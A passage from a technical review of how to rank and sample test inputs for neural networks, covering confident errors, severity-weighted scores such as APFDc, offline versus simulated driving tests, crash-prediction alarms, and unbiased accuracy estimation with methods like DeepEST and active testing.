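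### The effect on retraining

Hu and colleagues also retrained the networks on the selected inputs. They split each pool in half, selected inputs from one half, and measured accuracy on the other. They report that with the uncertain but correct inputs, 55 of 80 retrained networks lost accuracy. Their detailed results show 55 losses among 90 networks, but this count includes seven losses from random choice. The eight selection methods alone produced 48 losses among 80 networks.

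The experiment's design probably explains many of these losses. The half used to measure accuracy also contained uncertain inputs that the original network got right by a tiny margin. Retraining could make some of these answers wrong, but it couldn't improve accuracy on these inputs. Even choosing inputs at random, which had raised accuracy by an average of 1.6 points on the original data, lowered it by 1.0 point here.

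Most networks still improved when the data included confident errors, by 1.5 points on average compared with 2.7 on the original data. Labelling uncertain but correct inputs was therefore a bigger problem for retraining than the confident errors were, but missing those errors is worse for a tester worried about danger.

### How common confident errors are in natural data

The obvious objection to this study is that its difficult inputs were manufactured. A well-calibrated network that splits its probability almost evenly between two classes should be wrong about half the time, but the genetic algorithm kept only images that the network classified correctly, and it produced enough of them to use up the whole labelling budget. Hu and colleagues wanted to show that these weaknesses are easy to expose, and their results don't show how often such inputs occur in practice.

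The results on the original pools are more informative. For five of the ten networks, the tester could label more inputs than there were failures, so the score is the share of all failures that DeepGini ranked in the first tenth of the list. The last column is calculated from the study's accuracies and scores.

| Data and network | Failures | Share in the first tenth | Failures left in the rest |
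|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, LeNet-5 | 113 | 95% | about 6 |
| Digits, LeNet-1 | 193 | 92% | about 15 |
| House numbers, ResNet20 | 415 | 73% | about 112 |
| Traffic signs, VGG16 | 874 | 64% | about 315 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 861 | 54% | about 396 |

Many of the remaining failures will lie just past the cut-off, so not all of them are confident errors. Even so, the problem depends greatly on the task. A tester who checked the first tenth of the ranked inputs would miss very few failures on the digits but almost half of them on CIFAR-10.

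There are also individual examples of confident errors on natural inputs. *A3Rank* shows two natural photographs that a classifier labelled with more than 90% probability, one correctly and one incorrectly, and reports that a leading ranking method could not tell them apart. Histograms of the network's confidence on its natural failures and on its correct predictions would be better evidence, because they would show how far down the list a tester has to go to reach each failure.

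### How adversarial test data flatter a ranking

Manufactured inputs can also make a method look better than it is. Weiss and Tonella avoided adversarial images because a typical attack stops as soon as a wrong class has the highest probability, which leaves the other classes with fairly high probabilities.

Suppose an attack on a picture of a 7 stops when the network gives 50% to "1", 48% to "7" and 2% to another digit. DeepGini is 0.52, so the image ranks near the top. If the attack continues until "1" has 98% and two other digits have 1% each, DeepGini is only 0.04. The network misclassifies the image in both cases, but whether the ranking finds it depends on when the attack stops. This may be why DeepGini did so well on the adversarial images in its original study, yet hardly better than chance on some of the ones Li and colleagues used to test DuFP.

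In the original study, Feng and colleagues added 39,705 adversarial images to 10,000 ordinary digits, and DeepGini scored 0.991. Weiss and Tonella compare this with their own result of 87.8% on a pool that included corrupted digits, such as blurred ones. The comparison exaggerates the difference because 0.991 is a rescaled APFD score and 87.8% is a plain one. About 80% of the inputs in the adversarial pool fail, so even a perfect ordering would have a plain APFD of about 0.60.

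On the rescaled version, the corrupted digits score about 0.90. The ranking still puts about 10% of pairs of one failing and one correctly classified input in the wrong order, compared with 1% in the adversarial pool. The two studies used different networks, so the type of test data may not explain the whole difference. Corrupted images are a fairer test in one respect, because the corruption doesn't depend on the network's output.

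### Sorting the pool before ranking it

Hu and colleagues recommend that new methods use features of the input as well as the output probabilities. They also suggest checking a pool for unfamiliar data before using it for retraining.

RTS, a selection method from 2023, sorts a pool into noise, inputs that the network probably gets right, and suspicious inputs. It gives the groups different priorities and then ranks the inputs within each one, to keep noisy inputs from using up the budget. In a comparison with 14 other methods on six datasets, RTS found between 9% and 177% more failures when the tester could label 2.5% of the pool. These figures don't separate confident errors from other failures. RTS may still rank a confident error late if it places it among the inputs that the network probably gets right.

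### Paying people to find confident errors

In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost asked people to look for errors in classifiers that protect advertisers by detecting web pages with hate speech or adult content. Fewer than one page in a thousand contains hate speech. If a classifier misses 5% of those pages, a tester who checks pages at random has to read about 20,000 to find one the classifier missed.

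The researchers paid online workers to submit addresses of web pages that the classifier would get wrong. Workers earned up to 50 cents per error, and they earned the most for errors the classifier was most confident about. At first, many workers submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged as hate speech, because these were easier to find. The researchers then created a separate task for finding hate speech that the classifier had missed.

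For comparison, other people checked a random sample with equal numbers of pages from each confidence level. The error rate was 9% for hate speech and 16% for adult content, versus 27% and just over 25% among the workers' submissions. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had been 100% confident that the page was harmless.

The comparison favours the workers, because they saw the classifier's answer before deciding whether to submit a page. They could look at many pages and submit only the promising ones, whereas every page in the random sample counted. The finding about confidence is more convincing. Attenberg and colleagues also trained a model to tell the workers' missed pages from their false alarms, and it did well on examples held back from training. This suggests that the errors followed patterns.

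A public challenge described in *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* rewarded participants for finding photographs that leading classifiers got wrong. Such searches can reveal new kinds of error, but they don't show how often those errors occur.

### Searching among the confident predictions

Lakkaraju and colleagues automated part of the search. Their method needs only the model's predictions and confidence scores, and a person who can supply correct labels:

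1. Choose a class for which false alarms would be costly, and collect the inputs that the model confidently assigns to it.
2. Group inputs that have similar features and similar confidence.
3. Check one input from each group.
4. Keep checking inputs from the groups that have produced the most errors, but return sometimes to groups with few checks.

Step 4 is a bandit algorithm, named after slot machines, because it has to balance known payoffs against untried options. In simplified form, it picks the group with the highest value of

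$$\bar{u}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{N_i}}$$

Here $\bar{u}_i$ is the average payoff from group $i$ so far, $N_i$ is the number of checks in that group and $N$ is the total. The second term is larger for groups with few checks. The full version gives less weight to older results, because each error found leaves fewer in the group.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on black dogs and on cats of other colours, then searched its confident "cat" predictions for mistakes. The search checked many images from groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and few of white cats, which the classifier mostly got right. The search did better than choosing at random, ranking by uncertainty, and ranking by distance from the training data.

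The experiment suited the method because removing whole subgroups from the training data produces errors that cluster together, whereas the search would have no cluster to follow to an isolated error. The threshold for a confident prediction was also only 65%, far below the confidence of the errors that come last in a ranking.

Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, object that this search keeps returning to the same kind of error. In their own cat and dog experiment, most of the first five errors it found were similar tabby cats near a cage. They propose a score that gives little credit for near-copies:

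$$U(S) = \sum_{x} \text{confidence}(x) \cdot \max_{q \in S} \text{similarity}(x, q)$$

The sum runs over all confident predictions, and $S$ is the set of errors found so far. A new error that resembles one already in $S$ hardly changes the total.

Judged by this score, the bandit search did worse than checking the least confident of the confident predictions. Bansal and Weld's method, which at each step picks the input with the highest expected gain, beat the bandit search by 24% to 46% on four datasets. Some advantage is expected, since the bandit search was not designed for this score. On average, Bansal and Weld's method reached 60.9% of the score of a search that knew where all the errors were.

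By design, the score gives more credit for errors on inputs that resemble many others in the data. That suits a developer looking for common weaknesses, but an isolated error such as the wet seam would add almost nothing to the score, however much harm it could do.

*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* combines automatic search with human knowledge. The method learns simple rules that imitate the model's confident predictions, then shows them to workers and asks for exceptions. For the runway network, one rule might be that a long bright line on the pavement is the centre line. Someone who knows airports could suggest wet seams as an exception, even if the test pool contained no picture of one.

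## From wrong predictions to dangerous behaviour

Even a method that found every confident error would not identify which errors were dangerous. A photo app can label a spaniel a setter with 99% confidence without harming anyone, while a car may leave the road if its steering angle is slightly wrong.

How much harm a wrong prediction does depends on the kind of error. If a program that reads skin scans calls a harmless mole cancerous, the patient has an unnecessary biopsy, but if it calls a cancer harmless, the patient may die. The harm also depends on the rest of the system, because a prediction usually causes harm only through it. The system may compensate for a single error, or it may let many small ones add up to an accident.

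### Weighting errors by severity

The severity-weighted score that software engineers proposed in 2001 is APFDc, short for cost-cognizant APFD:

$$\text{APFD}_c = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\left(\sum_{j=p_i}^{n} t_j - \tfrac{1}{2}\,t_{p_i}\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} t_j \;\times\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i}$$

Here $f_i$ is the severity of failure $i$, $p_i$ is its position in the ordering, and $t_j$ is the cost of the test at position $j$. If all tests cost the same, the formula becomes

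$$\text{APFD}_c = 1 - \frac{\sum_i f_i\,p_i}{n\sum_i f_i} + \frac{1}{2n}$$

which is plain APFD when all the severities are equal too.

Suppose a pool of 10,000 inputs contains 105 failures. A ranking puts 100 harmless errors in the first 100 places and five dangerous ones in the last five. The positions of the harmless errors add up to 5,050, and those of the dangerous errors add up to 49,990. Plain APFD is

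$$1 - \frac{5{,}050 + 49{,}990}{10{,}000 \times 105} + 0.00005 = 0.948$$

Now let each dangerous error count as much as 100 harmless ones. The total severity is $100 \times 1 + 5 \times 100 = 600$, and the score becomes

$$1 - \frac{5{,}050 + 100 \times 49{,}990}{10{,}000 \times 600} + 0.00005 = 0.166$$

The same ordering scores 94.8% on plain APFD and 16.6% on APFDc. A tester who checked the first 1,000 inputs would find 95% of the failures but none of the dangerous ones. Moving the five dangerous errors to the front would raise plain APFD by less than five points, to 99.5%, but raise APFDc to 99.9%.

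The score depends heavily on the weight, which someone has to choose. If each dangerous error counts as much as 20 harmless ones, the five dangerous errors together count as much as the 100 harmless ones, and the ordering scores 49.8%, about the same as random order. With a weight of 1,000, it scores 2%. A team that can't agree on a weight can report dangerous failures separately, for example as the number found within the labelling budget.

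### Ranking by expected harm

APFDc judges an ordering after the tester knows which inputs failed and how badly. To rank inputs by harm in advance, the tester has to estimate both how likely a failure is and how much it would cost. For a classifier, the expected harm of a prediction is

$$H(x) = \sum_{j} p_j(x)\, C(j, \hat y)$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted class and $C(j, \hat y)$ is the cost of predicting $\hat y$ when the right answer is $j$. A correct prediction costs nothing. Suppose that missing a cancer costs 100 and a false alarm costs 1:

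| Scan | Prediction | Probability of cancer | DeepGini | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Harmless | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.10 × 100 = 10 |
| B | Cancer | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 × 1 = 0.45 |

DeepGini ranks B first because the network is less sure about it. Ranking by expected harm puts A first, because its expected harm is more than 20 times that of B. If some scans take longer to check than others, the tester can divide each scan's expected harm by its checking time.

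Calibration matters more for this ranking than for one based on uncertainty alone. If the network gave scan A only a 0.1% chance of cancer when the true chance was 10%, the scan's expected harm would fall to 0.1, and it would rank below B.

The costs also change only how the scans that the network classifies as harmless rank against those it classifies as cancer. Among the scans classified as harmless, the order still follows the predicted probability of cancer, so a cancer to which the network assigns a very low probability still comes near the end of that group.

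Driving is harder because the cost also depends on where the car is, so a fixed cost for each type of error isn't enough.

### Saving labels at Hyundai

The 2020 Hyundai study by Kim and colleagues is an early industrial test of whether surprise can reduce labelling. The company's network assigns every pixel of a road image to a class, such as vehicle, lane or road marking, so people have to label each image by colouring in every object by hand. From public prices for labelling services, the researchers estimated that labelling one second of video could cost 300 to 600 dollars.

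They measured errors by overlap, which is the number of pixels in both the predicted and the labelled area divided by the number in either. More surprising images tended to have less overlap. For vehicles, lanes, road markings and the road surface, the rank correlations between overlap and the Mahalanobis version of surprise ranged from −0.46 to −0.72. The most surprising images included complex shadows, several vehicles at once, or strong headlights at night.

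The researchers then worked out what would happen if the company left the least surprising half of the images unlabelled. For vehicles, lanes and road markings, fewer than 5% of the skipped images had an overlap below 0.5. That is a good result for a team trying to halve its labelling bill. But vehicles appeared in 972 of the 2,186 test images, and if half of those 972 went unlabelled, up to 24 of the skipped images could still contain badly outlined vehicles.

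Overlap is also a poor measure of harm. Suppose a nearby lorry fills 9,900 pixels and a distant motorcycle fills 100. A network that outlines the lorry perfectly and misses the motorcycle has an overlap of 0.99 for vehicles, so the image counts as a success.

### Testing images and testing drives

Image labels also don't show what the car does next. In offline testing, testers give a network recorded images and compare its outputs with the right answers. In online or closed-loop testing, the network's outputs steer a car, usually a simulated one, and so affect which images the network receives next.

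*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Haq et al., 2021) compared offline and online testing on three steering networks from 2016. It used 90 simulated scenarios with different roads, weather and traffic, up from 50 in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019). A network passed the offline test if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees, and the online test if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre.

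The researchers chose 2.5 degrees to make the two limits comparable. A car travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers about 22.5 metres in 2.7 seconds, and if it heads 2.5 degrees off course, it drifts about a metre sideways. The table shows the number of scenarios with each result:

| Network | Passed both | Passed only offline | Passed only online | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
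| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The two tests disagreed in 46%, 63% and 60% of scenarios for the three networks. The car strayed too far in 224 drives in total, and 150 of those passed the offline test. In the two drives that failed only the offline test, both results were close to the limits, and the car would have strayed further on a longer road. The study therefore found almost no cases in which the car stayed within the limit despite a large average prediction error, although the car may have recovered from single bad predictions.

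In one drive, the steering error was below one degree for every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane. By the earlier calculation, a steady one-degree error takes a car a metre off course in about seven seconds. One-degree errors that alternate between left and right would mostly cancel out, even though their average size is the same.

No ranking of the images from that drive could have revealed the danger, because no image would count as a failure under any sensible threshold. Zhang and colleagues use eleven thresholds for steering errors, and errors this small exceed only the lowest, which is zero.

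These three networks drove badly in most scenarios, so the results are about common failures, not rare ones. They had also been trained on real video, so the simulated images may have made them drive worse. The researchers checked this by pairing simulated sequences with real ones. The average errors differed by less than 2.5 degrees in about 96% of pairs for two of the networks, but in only 66% for Chauffeur.

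Offline tests would still be useful if testers knew when to trust them. Haq and colleagues looked for conditions, such as a type of road or weather, under which the two kinds of test agree. The rules they found predicted agreement correctly at most 71% of the time. Each simulated drive took up to 20 or 30 minutes on a desktop computer, so testers can't run every scenario.

### Choosing which drives to simulate

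Testers can rank whole drives instead of images, with the aim of saving simulation time rather than labels. SDC-Prioritizer, which Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Single and Multi-objective Test Cases Prioritization for Self-driving Cars in Virtual Environments*, orders drives before any of them run:

1. Describe each road by 16 features, such as its length, the number of turns and the sharpest angle.
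2. Combine overlapping features to leave ten.
3. Use a genetic algorithm to search for orderings that put varied roads and quick tests first, and choose one that balances the two aims.

A test failed if the car left its lane. In one set of 1,178 tests, 312 failed. SDC-Prioritizer's ordering found 234 of these failures in the first fifth of the running time, compared with 203 for a simpler method that picks one test at a time and 87 for random order. In a set of 5,630 tests with 1,045 failures, the figures were 845, 760 and 225. The study's counts for another set are harder to trust, because random order found only 154 of 2,543 failures in the first fifth of the time, when it should find about 500. Computing an ordering took about 12 minutes, while running a full set of tests took between 16 and 106 hours.

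The two driving programs in this study had access to the road layout and did not depend on recognising it in camera images. The results show that road shape helps to predict failures, but they therefore don't show how well the method would find a vision network's mistakes.

Birchler and colleagues scored the orderings by APFDc but gave every failure the same severity, because they knew of no technique for measuring severity in self-driving cars. Their version of the score therefore accounts only for running time, and treats a car that drifts slowly over the line the same as one that leaves the road at high speed on a bend.

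Shin and colleagues ordered acceptance tests for a satellite by the risk of damage to its hardware, while also trying to fit as many tests as possible into the available time. This is closer to ranking by expected harm, although the harm is to equipment.

More recent work has mostly continued to count failures. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) compared five tools for selecting simulated drives, using 36 test suites with 32,580 tests in total. The tools could learn from 80% of each suite and then had to pick likely failures from the remaining 20%.

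On average, 80% of the tests chosen by the best tool, ITS4SDC, were failures, compared with 38% for random selection. It needed less than half as much simulation time per failure. It picked about 68 of the roughly 180 tests in each suite, so it probably found around four-fifths of the failures.

Those failures were common, with a rate of 38%, so a typical suite contained about 275 for the tools to learn from. None of the competition's six measures reflects severity, and no tool clearly chose more varied roads than random selection. The organisers plan to add obstacles and weather in later years, which would at least let failures differ in severity, from leaving an empty road to hitting a tree.

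Other researchers are working on similar selection problems. *An LSTM-based Test Selection Method for Self-Driving Cars* (2025) selects tests with a type of network that reads sequences, and *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) examines which road and vehicle properties matter for safety testing.

### Predicting a crash seconds ahead

A car can also compute the signals that rank test inputs while it drives, and raise an alarm when a signal passes a threshold. Experiments with such alarms record whether the car then crashes or leaves the road, which tests the signals against the behaviour of the whole system.

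An early study, *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2019), used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on familiar scenes usually rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly, so its reconstruction error measures how surprising a scene is.

The researchers tested three steering networks on three simulated tracks, in ordinary conditions and in rain, snow, fog and changing light. They divided the recordings into windows of about three seconds. An alarm counted as correct if its window ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road, which would leave time to react. They set the alarm threshold so that about 5% of windows in ordinary driving would produce a false alarm.

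In the unusual conditions, the best autoencoder detected 405 of these events and missed 121. It also raised false alarms in 1,027 uneventful windows (11.9% of them), so only 28% of its alarms were correct. A stricter threshold reduced false alarms to 619, but also reduced the number of events detected to 294.

The same signal looks much better as a ranking. Its AUROC was 0.92, so a window before a crash or departure scored higher than an uneventful one 92% of the time. Most alarms were still false because uneventful windows outnumbered the others by about 16 to one.

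The number of false alarms per crash grows as crashes become rarer. Suppose a car driving in ordinary conditions would crash once in 10,000 windows, or about eight hours. At the false alarm rates measured in ordinary driving, the first threshold (4.6%) would give about 460 false alarms for every crash, and the stricter one (0.2%) would give about 20. The stricter threshold would also miss almost half of the crashes if it detected them no better than in the experiment.

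*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) replaces reconstruction error with uncertainty. It tests Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles, which are groups of separately trained networks. The more the steering angles from an ensemble's networks differ, the higher the uncertainty.

Their recordings contained 265 failures, some in bad weather and others in sunshine with deliberately faulty steering networks. These are the average results for alarms in the last one to three seconds before a failure:

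| Method | Failures caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 94% | 96% |
| Ensemble of 10 networks | 96% | 79% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 94% | 78% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 92% | 37% |
| Autoencoder | 79% | 60% |

Ensembles did best, and the largest took only 18 milliseconds per image. The autoencoder's results cannot be compared with those from the 2019 study, because that study required a longer warning.

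In extreme weather, 58% of the alarms from the ensemble of five were false, so the claim in the paper's abstract that ensembles detect most failures "without any false alarms" holds only in some conditions. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the false alarms were counted in normal or abnormal driving, so it's unclear how many a driver would experience on an ordinary day.

The largest ensemble caught every failure one second ahead but only 84% three seconds ahead. A car that is about to leave the road is probably already out of position, which gives its camera an unusual view. Some of the failures the ensemble caught may therefore have been departures that had already begun. Detecting those is useful for an emergency stop but less useful for choosing scenarios to test.

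For the faulty steering networks, the uncertainty came from an ensemble of newly trained networks, which could serve as a check on the faulty ones. This check would not help if all the networks had learned the same mistake, which is also true of the learned rankers that count disagreements.

### How five studies treat severity

Neither of these alarm studies graded failures by severity, and the same is true of the main studies of ranking and selection in the following table. None of the five weights a failure by the harm it would cause:

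| Study | What counts as a failure | Closest thing to severity |
|---|---|---|
| Byun and colleagues, 2019 | A wrong digit, or a runway error above a fixed threshold | None |
| Kim and colleagues, 2020 | Too little overlap with the labelled area | The amount of overlap |
| Birchler and colleagues, 2021 | The car leaves its lane | A severity term with the same value for every failure |
| Birchler and colleagues, 2025 | A failed simulated drive | None |
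| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | A wrong class, or a steering error above a threshold | The size of the error, at eleven thresholds |

This sample is small and excludes the papers that introduced DeepGini and PRIMA. But it covers images, simulated drives, an industrial case and a broad recent comparison, so the omission in these papers is not limited to one kind of test.

The size of an error is the easiest substitute for its severity, but it isn't enough. For the runway network, Byun and colleagues put the errors in distance and heading on a common scale and averaged them, ignoring their direction. This measure would count two equal errors in opposite directions the same, even if one would steer an aircraft near the edge of the pavement back towards the centre and the other would steer it onto the grass.

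The flight simulator that produced the images also models how the aircraft moves. For each failing image, the researchers could have let the network steer for a few more seconds and recorded whether the aircraft left the pavement and at what speed. Those records could provide the severities used to calculate APFDc, so nobody would have to guess the harm from a single image.

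## What a ranked sample can say about rare failure rates

The harm a failure does over a year depends on how often it occurs and how severe it is. Finding one image that would make a network steer an aircraft onto the grass proves that the failure can happen, but doesn't show whether it will happen once in a thousand trips or once in ten million. Estimating that rate requires a different kind of sample from the one that finds failures fastest.

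In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) found that five responses per prompt were enough to estimate a model's overall rate of unsafe responses but missed about half of the prompts that could produce one. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model, 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark. With five responses per prompt, 7.50% of the responses were unsafe. In a separate run with 150 responses per prompt, 7.54% were unsafe, but the number of prompts known to produce an unsafe response rose from 771 to 1,554.

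### Why the top of a ranking gives the wrong rate

The top inputs in a good ranking fail more often than the rest, so their failure rate overstates the rate in the whole pool. Statisticians call this selection bias.

Zhang and colleagues compared the accuracy on the inputs that each method selected with the accuracy on the whole pool. On classification tasks, the two differed by an average of 1.97 percentage points for random selection, 35.87 for DeepGini and 73.07 for DSA. On the half-adversarial digits, DSA selected only failures, so a tester who used its sample to estimate accuracy on the whole pool would have reported zero instead of 50%.

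Labelling more inputs removes little of the bias. On one pool of film reviews, increasing the number of labelled inputs from 50–200 to 500–1,000 cut the average error of random selection from 4.12 points to 1.29, but cut DSA's only from 80.83 to 66.37.

Selection bias can also make a network look safer than it is. On another pool of reviews, where the network's true accuracy was 85.5%, samples chosen by neuron coverage ranking contained less than one failure each on average, and accuracy on them was about 99%.

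### The rule of three

Suppose a tester checks $n$ inputs drawn at random and none of them fails. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the rate is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure.

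A small random sample often contains no failures even when the model fails on some inputs. In *Operation is the hardest teacher*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021) drew small random samples for a digit classifier with 99.05% accuracy, and 18 of 30 samples contained no failures. Chance alone would produce about that many with 50 inputs per sample, since $0.9905^{50}$ is 0.62. A tester who reported 100% accuracy from one of these samples would be wrong, while the rule of three would give an imprecise but correct upper limit of 6% on the failure rate.

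The rule assumes that every input had the same chance of selection, so it doesn't work for the top of a ranking. If a pool of 10,000 inputs contains 2,000 failures and the ranking puts them all at the end, the first 300 inputs will pass. The rule would then put the failure rate below 1% when it is 20%. If the ranking works well for the failure in question, 300 passing inputs from the top are stronger evidence of safety than 300 random ones. But a tester looking for an unknown kind of failure can't tell whether the ranking works well for it.

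### Correcting the bias with known probabilities

A tester can favour suspicious inputs and still estimate the failure rate by drawing inputs at random with known, unequal probabilities. The estimate then gives less weight to inputs that were more likely to be selected.

In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 inputs, a ranking signal gives high scores to 1,000, and 10% of these fail. It gives low scores to the other 9,000, and 0.1% of these fail. The pool therefore contains 100 + 9 = 109 failures, a rate of 1.09%.

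Suppose the tester makes 500 random draws from each group. On average, these contain 50 failures from the high group and half a failure from the low group, so the raw failure rate is 5.05%. Weighting each group's rate by its share of the pool corrects this:

$$0.1 \times 10\% + 0.9 \times 0.1\% = 1.09\%$$

The same idea works when every input has its own selection probability. If $\pi_i$ is the chance that a given draw picks input $i$, and $z_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator of the failure rate is

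$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{nN}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{z_i}{\pi_i}$$

where $n$ is the number of draws and $N$ the size of the pool. In the example, a failure in the high group adds 0.02 percentage points to the estimate, and one in the low group adds 0.18. Every input needs some chance of selection. A tester who simply takes the top 1,000 gives the other 9,000 a probability of zero, and no weight can make up for that.

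How the tester divides the draws affects the number of failures found and the precision of the estimate. The table compares ways to use 1,000 draws, assuming the tester may draw the same input more than once. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate.

| Draws from high / low group | Expected failures found | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain random draws from the whole pool | 11 | 0.33 |
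| 500 / 500 | 51 | 0.18 |
| 917 / 83 | 92 | 0.33 |
| 990 / 10 | 99 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 / 0 | 100 | No valid estimate |

The even split is close to the best one for estimating the rate. Neyman allocation, which gives each group draws in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its outcomes, would split them 513 to 487. A split of 917 to 83, in proportion to each group's expected number of failures, finds eight times as many failures as plain random draws and estimates the rate with the same precision. Moving even more draws to the group with more expected failures finds only a few more failures and loses much of the precision.

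The weighted estimate is right on average over many samples, but a tester usually draws only one. With 500 draws from the low group, the chance of finding no failures there is $0.999^{500}$, or about 61%. If that happens, the estimate for the whole pool would be about 1.00% instead of 1.09%, which seems harmless.

It matters more if the nine failures in the low group are the dangerous ones. Their true rate is 0.09% of the pool. The tester would estimate it as zero in 61% of studies and as at least 0.18% in the rest, so no single study would get it right. The rule of three does apply within the low group, because those draws were random. It gives an upper limit of 0.6% of that group, or 54 failures, and a tester should report that limit next to the estimate.

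### DeepEST and DeepSample

DeepEST, the method that Guerriero and colleagues proposed in 2021, looks for failures and estimates accuracy from the same labels:

1. Score each input by the network's confidence, by a surprise measure, or by a combination of confidence and DSA.
2. Draw the first input at random.
3. Make 20% of the later draws at random too. In the other 80%, favour inputs with suspicious scores once the sample contains an input that passes a set threshold.
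4. After each draw, estimate the number of failures in the pool as the failures already found, plus the new result divided by its selection probability.
5. Average these estimates and divide by the size of the pool.

For example, a tester might have found three failures before drawing an input that had a 1 in 500 chance of selection. The estimate from that draw is 3 + 500 = 503 failures if the input fails, and 3 if it passes. Neither estimate is sensible alone, but the average of such estimates over many draws approaches the true number.

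The researchers tested DeepEST on five networks with 200 labels each, and repeated each experiment 30 times. Each cell gives the average number of failures found, followed by the ratio of the accuracy estimate's squared error to that of random sampling. A ratio below 1 means the estimate was better than random sampling's.

| Data and network | Random | DeepEST, confidence | DeepEST, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
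| Digits, ConvNet5 | 1.9 / 1 | 44.6 / 1.2 | 11.9 / 0.13 |
| Digits, LeNet-5 | 2.8 / 1 | 65.1 / 1.6 | 24.1 / 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet12 | 37.9 / 1 | 106.1 / 1.6 | 70.8 / 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 12.6 / 1 | 85.0 / 7.2 | 24.9 / 2.0 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 57.3 / 1 | 131.2 / 3.3 | 108.7 / 1.5 |

The confidence version found the most failures on all five networks, but its estimates were always less precise than those from random sampling. The combined version found fewer failures but gave better estimates on three of the networks. In the worked pool, drawing inputs in proportion to their chance of failure gives no better an estimate than random sampling, but spreading the draws more evenly does. This may explain the combined version's better estimates, since adding DSA probably spreads the draws more evenly, because a confident prediction can still have a fairly high surprise score.

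Zhang and colleagues report a much worse result for DeepEST, an average error of 22.68 points on classification tasks, but they seem to have calculated it without DeepEST's weights. On the LeNet-5 digits, DeepEST's samples averaged about 35 failures in 125 inputs, a raw failure rate of 28%, against a true rate of 1.3%. The difference of 26.7 points is close to the 26.35 points they report for this network. Their figure is therefore weak evidence of how well DeepEST estimates accuracy when a tester uses it as intended.

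*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) compared eight sampling techniques on 11 networks, with budgets from 50 to 800 labels. The table shows four of the techniques. The failure counts are averages for 200 labelled digits, with confidence as the score. The last column shows how often each technique was among the three best at estimating accuracy, across 24 overlapping summaries of the results.

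| Technique | Failures found | Among the best three |
|---|---|---|
| Plain random sampling | 14.6 | 12 of 24 |
| Groups by score, with random draws in each group | 38.4 | 22 of 24 |
| Draws in proportion to the score | 69.8 | 11 of 24 |
| DeepEST | 80.5 | 0 of 24 |

The technique that used scores only to form groups gave the most reliable estimates. Drawing inputs in proportion to their scores was the best compromise between the two aims. Plain random sampling did surprisingly well for a method that uses no information about the network.

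Another technique chose a group with probability proportional to the group's total score, then chose an input from that group at random. Its estimates sometimes jumped when it found a failure among inputs scored as safe, such as a confident error. On some networks, its estimates were better with 50 labels than with 800.

Any method that draws by score can have this problem. Suppose the score is one minus the network's highest probability and averages 0.2 over the pool. An input that the network gets wrong with 99.9% confidence has a score of 0.001, so it is 200 times less likely to enter the sample than under random sampling, and it counts 200 times as much if it does. In a sample of 200, this one failure would add 100 percentage points to the estimated failure rate. DeepEST's random draws limit this effect, because no input can count more than about five times as much as it would in a random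 sample.

Removing such jumps as outliers would be a mistake, because they offset the slightly low estimates from all the samples in which the method missed the confident errors.

### Active testing

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, apply the same correction to other measures of performance, and use the labels collected so far to choose the next input. They mostly estimate a network's average loss, a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the right answer. Their estimate is

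$$\hat R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m L_m, \qquad v_m = 1 + (r_m - 1)\,\frac{N-M}{N-m}$$

where $M$ is the labelling budget, $L_m$ is the loss on the $m$-th input drawn and $r_m$ is the chance that this input would have had in a plain random draw at that step, divided by the chance that it actually had. If all the remaining inputs have the same chance, every weight $v_m$ is 1. An input with twice that chance gets a weight of about one half, as long as most of the pool is still unlabelled.

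The ideal method would draw inputs in proportion to their actual loss. A single label would then give the exact average loss, but the tester would need to know every label beforehand. Kossen and colleagues instead estimate the loss with a second model, called a surrogate.

The network under test makes a poor surrogate for itself because it assigns low uncertainty to its own confident errors. For a clothing classifier trained on 250 images, drawing inputs by the network's own entropy gave worse estimates than random sampling. The best surrogate was a random forest, a much simpler model that makes different mistakes. On CIFAR-100, the network's entropy underestimated the loss on some confident errors by orders of magnitude, while an ensemble of networks avoided most of these underestimates.

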